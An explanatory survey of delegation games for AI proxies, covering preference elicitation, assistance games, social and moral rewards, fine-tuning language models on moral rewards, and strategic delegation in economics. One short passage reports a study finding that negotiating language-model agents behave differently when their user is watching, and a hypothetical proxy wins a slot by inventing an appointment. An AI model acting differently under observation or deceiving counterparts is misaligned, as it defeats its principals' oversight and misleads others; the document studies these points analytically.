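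In a further test, an observer saw only a sample of outcomes, with the payoffs of agents and principals, and had to estimate the four measures. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. Judging capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, and if they always play equally well, the sample may never include the better and worse outcomes. Ana would have the same trouble judging a single agent, because a poor slot might mean either that her agent is weak or that Ben's agent would never have offered a better one.

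### Asking the person

The observer in that test could see the principals' payoffs, but a real proxy has to learn them from a person. *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the main obstacles to software that negotiates for people. Research on negotiating agents, including those in an annual competition, had usually assumed that the user's preferences were known, but real users often can't or won't answer many questions. The researchers call this "elicitation fatigue" and expect it to be worst in matters such as privacy settings, where people are reluctant to spend any time.

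They suggest asking less at the start and more during the negotiation, when the agent knows which answers matter. The value of a question is how much the agent expects the answer to improve the result. Suppose that Ben's agent will accept either Thursday at two, which Ana scores at 0.5, or Friday at nine, which she has never scored. Her agent thinks 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely for Friday. Without asking, it should choose Friday, with an expected score of 0.6. If it asks, it can choose Friday when her answer is 0.9 and Thursday when it is 0.3, for an average of 0.7. The question is worth 0.1, so the agent should ask if the burden of interrupting Ana is less than that. If Thursday's score were only 0.2, Friday would be better either way and the question would be worth nothing.

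This calculation assumes that Ana has a definite score for Friday and can report it. Baarslag and colleagues doubt that people always can. The same person may rank two deals differently depending on whether she sees them as gains or losses, and in a negotiation the point of comparison is often what she thinks the other side is getting. The form of the question can therefore change the answer. Preferences also drift over weeks or months, so an agent that asked once and never again would end up pursuing what its user used to want. They recommend that a long-serving agent check its picture of the user from time to time, whenever the expected benefit is greater than the bother. (Whether any reward function can hold such preferences is a further dispute.)

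People also care about how an agent gets its results. Baarslag and colleagues cite research in which people's acceptance of a deal depended on its terms, whether they had lost face, whether the other side had listened, and how the deal affected the relationship. This complicates the idea that a proxy may use any means. If Ana's agent wins ten o'clock by inventing a dentist's appointment, she gets the slot she scored highest but may still be appalled. A delegation game can account for this because it assigns payoffs to combinations of moves, not just to meeting times. A slot won by lying can then have a lower payoff than the same slot won honestly, but someone has to ask Ana about methods as well as times. The researchers therefore want users to specify objectives and principles for how the agent acts, and to take responsibility for both.

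### Telling one's own proxy the truth

Asking people what they prefer is useful only if they answer honestly. In Chen and colleagues' model of weekend plans, Ana could gain by exaggerating her tastes to her own proxy. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) works out when a principal has no reason to exaggerate.

Ana can influence her proxy only through the description of herself that she gives it. Each description leads the proxy to some action, so by choosing a description she chooses among the actions the proxy could take. The most she can gain by lying is therefore how much better the best of those actions is for her than the one the proxy takes when she is honest. If the honest description already leads to the best action, she gains nothing by lying.

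Suppose a painting at auction is worth £80 to Ana, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. Her proxy bids whatever value she reports. If the winner pays the highest rival bid, Ana does best to report her true value, because a lower report could lose her the painting when she could have bought it for less than £80, and a higher one could make her pay more than £80. If the winner pays her own bid, reporting her true value gains her nothing, because she would pay exactly what the painting is worth to her. By reporting £40, she would win 40% of the time and gain £40 each time, or £16 on average.

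Ana lies in the second kind of auction because her naive proxy doesn't use her true value well. A proxy that knew the odds and bid half of whatever value she reported would get her the same result as the lie, so she could tell the truth again. This supports the view that a proxy should pursue its principal's ends by the best available means, since a proxy that does so gets honest instructions. But Ana also has no reason to lie to a proxy that ignores her instructions, so honest reports don't prove that a proxy is good. Dube also holds the other proxies' behaviour fixed. If they respond to what Ana's proxy is like, she may do better with a proxy whose objective differs from hers.

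### Assistance games

Ana could also let her proxy learn from what she does. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which software looks for a reward function that would make a person's observed behaviour optimal, or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in simply giving the machine the reward function it has inferred. First, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should get coffee for her, but if it adopted her reward function it would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the technique assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee will show it where the spare filters are, even though this delays her own coffee.

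Their alternative is the assistance game, in which the human and the robot share a reward that only the human knows at first. This gives her a reason to teach the robot and gives the robot a reason to learn. The robot's current belief about the reward captures everything relevant from what it has seen so far, so the best joint plan is much easier to compute than in most games with hidden information.

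The researchers work through a small case in which a human wants paperclips and staples, and θ is the weight she gives to paperclips, from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly better.

| The human makes | Her reward from that | The robot then makes | Her reward from that | Total |
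|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she clearly prefers staples, and makes 90. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 of her own reward but shows the robot that she cares about both, and gains about 4 overall. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A clone trained on her part of the session would learn that she likes to make one of each, although she would have made two staples alone.

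Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then used a simulation to compare the two ways of demonstrating. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game, and the robot acted alone, from a random starting point, for the second half. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations planned to teach it than after demonstrations that collected the most reward. In one case, the reward-collecting human steered straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned almost nothing about the rest of the grid, while the teaching human also visited the other good area.

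*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a test in which real people, rather than algorithms simulating them, worked with a robot on a recipe task. They succeeded more often with a robot that expected them to teach than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and most preferred the robot that expected teaching. Many described behaving the same way with both robots. One participant said that she had chosen her ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, whichever robot she was with. People may teach without being told to, in which case a proxy that interprets their behaviour as if they were only pursuing reward will misread it.

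Assistance games stayed very small for years. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work mostly had about ten possible reward settings or fewer, and goals such as collecting lemons. Their *Minecraft* game was a large step because it had an enormous number of possible houses. All these games still have one human and one assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that their best joint plans assume that the human and robot can both follow an agreed strategy, which real people can't be programmed to do. In a shared environment, Ben's agent may also be able to observe what Ana teaches her proxy. If she uses a shared calendar to show her proxy that two o'clock would do, Ben's agent can see that too.

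### One assistant for several people

Ana and Ben might instead share a single scheduling agent that tries to maximize their total payoff. This agent wouldn't be a proxy, since it wouldn't stand in for either of them, but it would avoid the Prisoner's Dilemma because there would no longer be two agents playing against each other. However, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that people may have an incentive to mislead a shared agent about their preferences.

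When several people teach one agent, each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the scheduler learns from the hours people keep and sets meetings at the average. Ana likes ten in the morning and Ben likes four in the afternoon, so it chooses one o'clock. If Ana starts coming in at eight, the meeting moves to noon. To get ten o'clock, she would have to act as if she preferred four in the morning. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for a common family of learning methods, a computer can quickly find the misleading demonstration that benefits a person most, so the system can't rely on cheating being hard to work out.

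A better learning rule wouldn't solve this. Gibbard's theorem, a result from voting theory, implies that any rule that never gives people a reason to misrepresent their preferences must let one person choose, allow only two outcomes, or pick at random between rules like these.

Fickinger and colleagues avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving demonstrations direct consequences for the person who makes them. If Ana has to work the hours she claims to like, she loses sleep by lying. The number β measures how much a person cares about the direct results of her demonstration compared with what the agent does afterwards. When rewards are whole numbers no higher than M, everyone is honest if β is greater than M. A smaller β also helps. In a vote among three people on three options, one third of the possible utility functions give a voter an opportunity for strategic voting when β is 0, and one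 ninth when β is 1.

However, lying may have to harm the demonstrator a great deal before she chooses to be honest. In the paper's simulated grid, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above 100, meaning that the demonstration mattered to her more than 100 times as much as everything the agent did afterwards. Few people would need an assistant for a task where its work mattered so little to them.

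Honest demonstrations may not be enough either, because they reveal little beyond each person's favourite. Suppose Ana scores three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben scores them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but it is nobody's favourite, so an agent that saw only their choices would have no evidence for it.

With separate proxies, Ana has less reason to mislead her own, since a capable proxy already does the best it can for her when she tells it the truth. But her conflict with Ben remains, now between their proxies, where Lemma 2 applies. The choice between a shared assistant and separate proxies therefore partly determines where people will be tempted to act strategically.

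### When alignment is good enough

No real proxy will match its principal's preferences perfectly. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) treats the difference between what a delegate pursues and what is good for its principal as an agency cost, the economists' term for what people lose when someone else acts for them. When one delegate passes work to another, the paper measures this cost against the welfare of the person at the start of the chain. For example, if Ana's agent hires a booking agent, the booking agent is still judged by what happens to Ana.

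Whether delegating is worthwhile despite this loss depends on what Ana would have achieved herself, and she has to decide before she knows how large the loss is. Older economic models of delegation assume that the principal knows her agent's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) drops that assumption and examines when delegation is rational if both the agent's alignment and its ability are uncertain. An agent with slightly wrong preferences may still be a good choice if it is much better informed than its principal or can do things that she can't. By this reasoning, Ana might sensibly use an agent that slightly overrates mornings if it sees twenty calendars and she sees only one.

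Ana must base such a decision on what she has seen the agent do, which may be a poor guide. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of language models that negotiate for users, finds that the user's presence changes the agent's behaviour. The measures in a delegation game, however, assume that each agent has a single utility function regardless of who is watching. If Ana tests her agent by sitting in on a few negotiations, she may learn only how well it represents her when she is there.

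## How intrinsic rewards encode a person's preferences

After finding out what Ana prefers, a designer still has to turn her preferences into a reward for her proxy. In a game, the environment supplies part of the reward, such as a point for each apple picked. The designer can add another part, which researchers usually call the intrinsic reward. A proxy may need one because people often care about more than their own payoff. Ana wants to meet at ten, but perhaps not if that would badly disrupt Ben's day, and a proxy trained only on how well each slot suits her would not learn this.

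### Three meanings of "intrinsic reward"

In much of reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward works like curiosity. An agent in a maze might earn a small bonus for entering a room it hasn't seen, which keeps it exploring until it finds the exit. The bonus helps the agent learn and doesn't represent anyone's preferences.

In research on social dilemmas, games in which each player's self-interest works against the group, "intrinsic reward" means any reward the designer builds into an agent. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the game's payoffs the extrinsic reward and encode an agent's moral preferences in the intrinsic reward. Some of their agents learn from the intrinsic reward alone.

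*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses the term in almost the opposite way. There, a person's intrinsic reward is what she wants for herself, and her concern for other people is a separate quantity called altruism. Ana's liking for ten o'clock would be part of her intrinsic reward, while her wish not to ruin Ben's day would be part of her altruism.

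### A weight on the other person's payoff

Most designs for agents that care about others have the same general form:

reward = own payoff + social term

The social term depends on what the other agents receive. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp et al., 2020) takes this idea from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. According to this theory, people in a game start from a "given matrix" of payoffs but act on an "effective matrix", in which they have adjusted those payoffs to reflect how they feel about the other person's result.

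The simplest adjustment gives the other person's payoff a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

reward = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

An agent with w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = 1/2 counts both people equally. The two self-driving cars from Sourbut and colleagues' delegation game show what the weight does. Suppose this time that each passenger has the same payoffs as her car had in the original table, so neither car misjudges what its passenger wants. With w = 0.3, the cars act on these rewards:

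| Roads taken | Passengers' payoffs | Cars' rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Both autobahn | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Car 1 autobahn, car 2 beachfront | 6, 2 | 4.8, 3.2 |
| Car 1 beachfront, car 2 autobahn | 2, 6 | 3.2, 4.8 |
| Both beachfront | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If car 2 takes the autobahn, car 1's reward is 3 on the autobahn and 2(1 − w) + 6w, or 2 + 4w, on the beachfront, so the beachfront is better when w exceeds 1/4. If car 2 takes the beachfront, car 1 gets 6 − 4w on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront, so it takes the autobahn whatever its weight. When both cars have a weight above 1/4, each prefers the road the other has not taken, and they can split up either way. The passengers' average reward rises from 3 to 4, but one passenger's reward rises to 6 while the other's falls to 2.

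The weight doesn't determine which passenger loses. When w is below 1/2, each car prefers that the other take the beachfront, and when w is above 1/2, each prefers to take it itself, so without a convention they may still choose the same road. At w = 1/2, there is also an equilibrium in which each car independently takes the autobahn 80% of the time, and the passengers average only 3.2. If the same two cars travel every day, they could take turns, and each passenger would average 4.

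If only car 1 has a weight above 1/4, its passenger always loses. Car 2 is selfish and takes the autobahn, so car 1 takes the beachfront. Passenger 1 then gets 2 and passenger 2 gets 6, whereas each would get 3 if both cars were selfish. McKee and colleagues quote a similar remark by the founders of interdependence theory that when one person acts for the other's benefit, the other often does better by looking after himself. Choosing a weight is therefore also a Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if two unselfish cars would take turns, a passenger with a selfish car gets 6 rather than 4 when the other car is unselfish, and 3 rather than 2 when the other car is selfish.

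The threshold of 1/4 is specific to this game. Game theorists measure such thresholds with the "selfishness level", the smallest multiple of the group's total payoff that, added to every player's payoff, makes the best outcome an equilibrium. For the cars it is 1/2, because adding half the total to a player's own payoff weights the players' payoffs in the same proportions as w = 1/4. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) took a first step towards extending the measure to games with many moves, such as those used to train learning agents.

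A weight is also meaningful only if the passengers' payoffs are on a common scale. Multiplying passenger 2's payoffs by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but lowers car 1's threshold to 1/31. Car 1 also has to know passenger 2's payoffs, and she can gain by exaggerating them.

### Inequity aversion

An agent might care about fairness rather than the total. In 2018, when most learning agents in social dilemmas were selfish, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had used to explain human behaviour in laboratory games and made it a reward for reinforcement learning:

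reward = own payoff − α × (others' average lead over me) − β × (my average lead over others)

Each average covers all the other players, and a player who isn't ahead counts as zero. The researchers describe α as a rough model of envy and β as a rough model of guilt. Since players rarely collect their rewards at the same time, the agents compare running totals in which recent rewards count most.

This reward doesn't help the two cars. When both are on the autobahn, they get 3 each, so there is no inequality. If car 1 moved to the beachfront, its passenger would get 2 and fall 4 behind, for a reward of 2 − 4α, which is worse than 3 however small α is. Guilt doesn't help either, because car 1 isn't ahead. Very strong guilt could even do harm, because with β above 1.5, a car would rather join the other on the beachfront, where both passengers get nothing, than take the autobahn alone and be 4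 ahead.

Inequity aversion helped in the two games that Hughes and colleagues studied, each with five players who earn a point per apple. In *Cleanup*, apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back in an area that players have stripped. Selfish agents failed at both games. Of the values tested, α = 5 and β = 0.05 gave the strongest results.

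Guilt worked best in *Cleanup*. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total return was high. Cleaning gives the others more apples, so an agent that is ahead quickly learns that cleaning reduces the gap. In the car game, by contrast, the only way to raise the total return is to create a gap. The benefit in *Cleanup* disappeared when the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward. They concluded that the reward helps largely because it penalises selfish behaviour at once, rather than when the apples run out.

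In *Harvest*, envy worked better, and one envious agent among five was enough to save the orchard. It policed the others with a beam that takes 1 point from its user and 50 from its target, but the group lost a huge number of points to these fines.

Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group had it. A person with a guilty proxy among selfish ones would be at a disadvantage, like the single generous car, because their proxy would do the cleaning while the others ate the apples.

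### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to describe how a person likes to divide things between herself and others. McKee and colleagues turned it into a reward by expressing each division as an angle:

angle = arctan(others' average payoff ÷ own payoff)

reward = own payoff − k × |target angle − actual angle|

The angle is 0° when an agent takes everything, 45° when all shares are equal, and 90° when the agent leaves everything to the others. The target angle is the agent's SVO, and k sets the strength of the penalty for missing it.

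*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), a follow-up, describes a prosocial orientation as a wish to maximise everyone's combined welfare. That description fits an agent with a weight of w = 1/2, which values the total, better than an agent with a 45° target, which values equality. The angle depends only on how the payoffs are divided, so it is the same whether both players get 3 or both get 300. In the car game, both cars on the autobahn are already at 45°, so a car with that target would stay there, as an inequity-averse car would. A car with a 90° target is closer to its target on the beachfront, where its angle is about 72°, and it goes there if k is large enough to make up for the lost point.

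The experiments of McKee and colleagues fit this reading. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play *Cleanup* or a version of *Harvest* with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same SVO, and in others the SVOs varied around an average. On the researchers' equality score, 1 means that everyone received the same amount:

| SVO in the population | *Harvest*: total return | *Harvest*: equality | *Cleanup*: total return | *Cleanup*: equality |
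|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Agents with a 45° target shared the harvest almost equally but collected barely more than selfish agents. Populations of pure altruists collected a lot, but very unequally. Each altruist's goal was for the others to get the apples, but some agents still had to eat them, so a few specialised in eating while the rest worked for them.

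McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations are better when equality counts as well as the total. The evidence for mixing itself is weaker than it appears in the table, because they trained no population in which every agent had an SVO of 75°. The mixed populations' lower average SVO may explain part of their advantage over pure altruists. When mixed and uniform populations both had an average SVO of 45°, the mixed ones had total returns of 764.1 in *Harvest* and 6.3 in *Cleanup*, not much more than the 665.9 and 1.1 of the uniform ones.

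Within a mixed population, agents with a higher SVO cleaned more waste and more often left the last apple in a patch alone. The target SVO that a designer sets therefore affects behaviour, although the agents ended up somewhat more selfish than their targets.

### Moral rewards

People have principles as well as a taste for certain divisions, such as Ana's objection to winning a slot by lying. In their 2023 work, Tennant and colleagues wrote such principles directly into the reward for two-player games in which each player repeatedly cooperates or defects:

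| Type of agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | own payoff + opponent's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the last round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs ÷ their sum) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

The utilitarian reward is equivalent to setting w = 1/2, apart from a factor of two. The deontological and kindness rewards depend on the players' actions, not their payoffs, so they are practical for a proxy whose counterpart keeps its payoffs secret. However, an agent trained only on the deontological reward has no incentive to earn anything for its principal, since a round that earns nothing scores as well as one that earns the maximum.

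Agents with different moral rewards also affect one another. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), a later study, found that some types of moral agent can steer selfish agents in a mixed population towards cooperation. This limits the lesson of the single generous car, which meets its opponent only once. Over many rounds, a selfish agent can learn that defecting no longer benefits it.

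These early agents kept small tables of numbers and could handle only the games they played. Language models can read a description of a new situation, but telling one to behave morally may not be enough. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had language models play repeated games in a setting that gave the choices moral weight, and found that they often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoffs.

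In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) therefore trained the principle into the model. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model with about 2 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 4 while the other player got nothing. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't simply repeat what it had learned about the game in earlier training. Its opponent was either another learning model or a fixed program that copied the model's last move.

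One of the rewards combined the game's payoff with the deontological penalty, so the agent could pursue its own interests within a limit. Defecting gains 1 point in the current round whatever the opponent does, so any penalty above 1 makes betraying a cooperator a net loss in that round. The agent can still retaliate against an opponent who has just defected, because the penalty doesn't apply. A proxy for Ana could have the same structure, with her slot scores as the payoff and a penalty for inventing appointments.

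Tennant and colleagues report that the model learned strategies that matched its moral rewards. Further training with a moral reward could also undo a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. This transfer is the most useful result for proxies, because nobody can write a payoff table for every situation in which Ana's agent will act. But the other games also had small payoff tables and two moves, which makes them very different from a negotiation in ordinary language.

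*MoralReason* (2025) trained language models on written moral dilemmas. It scored how closely each model's choices in unfamiliar dilemmas matched three ethical frameworks, with the three scores adding up to 1. Training on deontological ethics raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657, leaving 0.265 for utilitarianism and 0.079 for virtue ethics. Training on utilitarianism concentrated the scores more heavily on the target framework, but training on virtue ethics was less successful.

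A designer can also train on examples instead of a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used two existing utility functions from economics, one for a self-interested agent and one for an agent that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The researchers calculated the best moves under each function in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce them. The utility function still determines what the model learns, even though it isn't used as a reward during training. The moral agent wouldn't split up the two cars, because if everyone took the beachfront, everyone would get nothing.

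### Working out how much a person cares

In all these designs the researcher chooses the social term. A proxy for an actual person needs her own, and Villin and Dimitrakakis try to recover it from her behaviour. In their model, person i pursues this reward:

reward = own interests + λ × average of the others' own interests

The altruism level λ is 1 for someone who cares about the others as much as about herself, 0 for someone selfish, and negative for someone who wants them to do badly. For two people, λ equals w ÷ (1 − w), so the cars' threshold of w = 1/4 corresponds to λ = 1/3.

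Watching one group may not be enough to separate a person's own preferences from their concern for other people's. Suppose Ana often schedules meetings with Ben, who prefers four o'clock to ten by 0.8 points, and she agrees to each time about equally often. She may have no preference and not care about Ben's. Or she may prefer ten by 0.8 points and give his preference the same weight as her own, so that the two cancel out. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching more meetings with Ben won't show which is right.

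A few meetings between Ana and Cleo, who doesn't mind when they meet, would show which explanation is right. If Ana has no preference, she will keep choosing each meeting time about equally often. If she has been giving way to Ben, she will now usually choose ten. Her choices with Cleo give a second equation for the same two unknowns.

This example assumes that the observer already knows what Ben and Cleo want, and that the activity involves a single choice. In a longer activity, a record from one group can leave a person's own interests uncertain even when the observer knows how altruistic everyone is. Imagine that a cook gets a bonus for reaching the stove and loses the same amount when she leaves it. Her best way of cooking doesn't change, so an observer can't detect the bonus from any recording of it. With a different partner, her moves lead to different situations, so a hidden bonus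 that fitted her behaviour with the first partner may not fit her behaviour with the second.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who watches each person in two different groups can determine everyone's altruism exactly and everyone's own interests up to a constant, which makes no difference to their preferences. If groups have n members, n + 1 people are enough to form the necessary groups. For pairs, the observer could watch Ana with Ben, Ben with Cleo, and Ana with Cleo. The proof requires that the partners behave differently enough to lead to different situations, because a second partner who acts just like the first adds no information. It also assumes that everyone plays a noisy version of a Nash equilibrium, in which people are more likely to choose better moves but don't always do so.

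The researchers then dropped the equilibrium assumption and built a practical method. It uses the recordings to estimate how each person is likely to act in each situation, then looks for interests and altruism levels that would make those actions nearly the best available. They tested it on random three-player games, with players drawn from four simulated people whose altruism they knew. On a scale where 1 is the error of random guessing, the method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with recordings from all four possible groups of three, and 0.352 with the same number of recordings from only one group.

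A second method, which does assume noisy equilibrium play, needed the extra groups much less. Its error was 0.040 with them and 0.059 without. The proof concerns what behaviour alone can establish, and assumptions about which interests are likely can supply some of the missing information. The simulated people also played exactly as this method assumed, which real people wouldn't. The method was less reliable in games with four players.

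A test in a kitchen based on *Overcooked* shows why it is important for a proxy to separate a person's interests from their level of altruism. Three simulated cooks worked in pairs. One got points for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both, and all were either selfish or slightly spiteful. The researchers inferred each cook's interests from 1,000 recordings, then replaced one cook with an AI system that had the same interests but a new altruism level. With recordings from all three pairs, the partner's performance was very close to what it would have been with an ideal replacement, with an error of 0.025. The error was 0.330 with recordings from only one pair, and 0.548 when the replacement was a clone of the original cook.

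When the researchers used a rival method that had failed to separate the cooks' interests from their spite, making the replacement more altruistic did not help its partner and sometimes hurt it. The replacement was trying to give the partner something the partner didn't want. A proxy that gives weight to Ben's payoffs can fail in the same way if its estimate of what he likes is wrong.

These tests involved no real people, and the model relies on strong assumptions about them. The first is that everyone already knows what the others want, which is plausible for close colleagues but not for a buyer and a seller. The second is that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone. If Ana gives way to Ben because he is her manager, but would not for Cleo, we can learn nothing from her meetings with Cleo about how much she cares about Ben. Villin and Dimitrakakis mention altruism that changes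 with circumstances as a subject for later work.

### Whose weight is it?

Researchers in earlier studies chose these parameters to make groups perform well or agents learn. Hughes and colleagues kept the α and β that gave the strongest results, and McKee and colleagues searched for the k with the highest total return. Tennant and colleagues set the penalty of 5 in their 2023 games to be about as large as the biggest payoff. These are reasonable ways to study cooperation, but a proxy whose parameters are chosen this way acts on somebody else's view of how much its principal should care about others.

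When car 1 takes the beachfront, its passenger gets 2 instead of 3. If she gives the other passenger a weight of 0.3, the outcome is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.2, to her, and she is glad the car went that way. If her weight is 0.2, the outcome is worth only 2.8, and the car has given up payoff she wanted to keep. An observer who sees only the roads and the payoffs can't tell whether the car represents her faithfully or gives the other passenger too much weight.

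A designer can also count the same concern twice. Suppose each passenger gives the other a weight of 0.2 and reports utilities that already include it. If the designer mistakes these utilities for purely selfish ones and adds a weight of 0.1 on the other passenger's utility, the combined weight is 0.26. Neither weight alone would move a car off the autobahn, but the combined weight does, against both passengers' wishes. The designer therefore has to know whether a person's stated preferences already include a social term before adding one.

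There is still a case for a weight on other people's interests that nobody chose individually, provided it applies to everyone. Both passengers do better if both cars have the weight and take turns, but each would prefer that only their own car lacked it. A weight imposed on every car would work like a traffic rule, which people can welcome even if they would each break it if they could. If a company builds the weight into its own product alone, it is asking its customers to accept worse outcomes so that other people can gain. A designer might also change a proxy's reward to influence how others respond, for the benefit of the proxy's own principal.

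In their position paper *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) propose to start with explicit moral rewards and add a learned model of the particular user's moral preferences. Explicit rewards, which a designer writes down, take few resources to train with and are open to inspection, but they are simple and can't adapt to different users. Reward models learned from people's judgements can adapt, but the values in them are hard to see.

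Such a proxy would need a rule for cases where the layers disagree. Suppose the foundation includes a weight of 0.3 and passenger 1 has a weight of 0. Her car would take the beachfront under the foundation's weight and the autobahn under hers. If the foundation takes precedence, she loses a point she never agreed to give up. But if her preference overrides it, the built-in weight has no effect for the people whose cars would otherwise ignore everyone else.

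## The view that a proxy should have whatever objective serves the person best

An agent with exactly Ana's preferences can still get her a bad slot. She gives a Thursday meeting a score of 0.9 at ten o'clock, 0.5 at two and 0.1 at four, and gives no meeting a score of 0. If Ben's agent offers four o'clock and refuses any other time, her agent accepts, because 0.1 is better than nothing. Now suppose Ana's agent instead treats any meeting after noon as worse than no meeting, and Ben's agent knows this. Ben scores ten o'clock at 0.1, so he also prefers it to no meeting, and his agent offers it. Ana then gets 0.9 instead of 0.1 because her agent doesn't share her preferences.

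Supporters of this view think a designer should judge a proxy's objective by how well the principal does with it. The basic argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the power to concede. One way to do this is to hire an agent. The paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits Schelling with the idea and describes giving an agent irreversible instructions as a way for the principal to commit to a strategy.

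The tactic can backfire. If Ben's agent uses the same tactic and refuses to meet before noon, no slot satisfies both agents and they don't meet. The tactic also fails if Ben really can't do mornings, since Ana then gets 0 instead of the 0.1 a faithful agent would have got her. With these scores, the tactic is worth the risk as long as the chance that Ben can make ten o'clock is above one in nine.

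### Agents that sell too much

Economists call giving an agent an objective other than one's own, to change how others respond to the agent, "strategic delegation". They developed the theory for firms in which an owner who wants profit hires a manager. John Vickers (1985) considered managers whose rewards depend on output as well as profit, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, considered rewards that depend on sales revenue.

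Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product, and its price in pounds is 12 minus the total number of units they make. Each firm's agent chooses its output without seeing the other's choice. If one agent makes 4 units, the other earns (8 − q) × q by making q units, which is highest when q is also 4. Two faithful agents therefore make 4 units each, sell them at £4 and earn £16 each.

Now the first owner tells her agent to maximise profit plus £3 for every unit it sells. This agent would make 5.5 units even if its rival still made 4. The rival's agent takes this into account and cuts its output, because extra units are worth less to it when the price is low. The agents settle at 6 and 3 units, and the first owner's profit rises to £18 while the second's falls to £9.

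| Bonus per unit (firms 1 and 2) | Units made | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 4, 4 | £4 | £16, £16 |
| £3, none | 6, 3 | £3 | £18, £9 |
| £2.40, £2.40 | 4.8, 4.8 | £2.40 | £11.52, £11.52 |

The profits in the table exclude the bonus, which for a software agent is only a number in its objective. Owners would have to pay a human manager the bonus, but in Fershtman and Judd's model they can offset it with a lower fixed salary.

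The second owner can do the same thing. An owner's best bonus is a quarter of the difference between £12 and the rival's bonus, which makes it £3 against a faithful agent. In equilibrium, both owners choose £2.40 and earn £11.52 each, well below the £16 they had with faithful agents. An owner who went back to a faithful agent while the other kept the bonus would earn only £10.24. The choice of an agent is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the customers benefit from the lower price. Fershtman and Judd's formulas for two equal firms give the same profits, although their bonus on revenue would have no effect here, because revenue equals profit when there are no costs.

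Sourbut and colleagues leave aside how principals respond to one another's choice of agents. They judge outcomes by the principals' average payoff. The first owner's bonus is harmful by that standard because it lowers the average from £16 to £13.50, but she has no reason to care about the average.

Whether an owner should make her agent more or less aggressive depends on the kind of competition. Suppose the firms sell slightly different products and choose prices instead of quantities. Each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus the other's price. Two faithful agents charge £4 and earn £32 each. Here an owner wants the rival to charge more, and the rival will do so if her own agent charges more. In equilibrium each owner makes her agent act as if every sale cost it about 55p. Both agents then charge about £4.36 and each owner earns about £33.30, so this time both owners gain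 while customers pay higher prices. Fershtman and Judd prove the same reversal for a general class of such markets.

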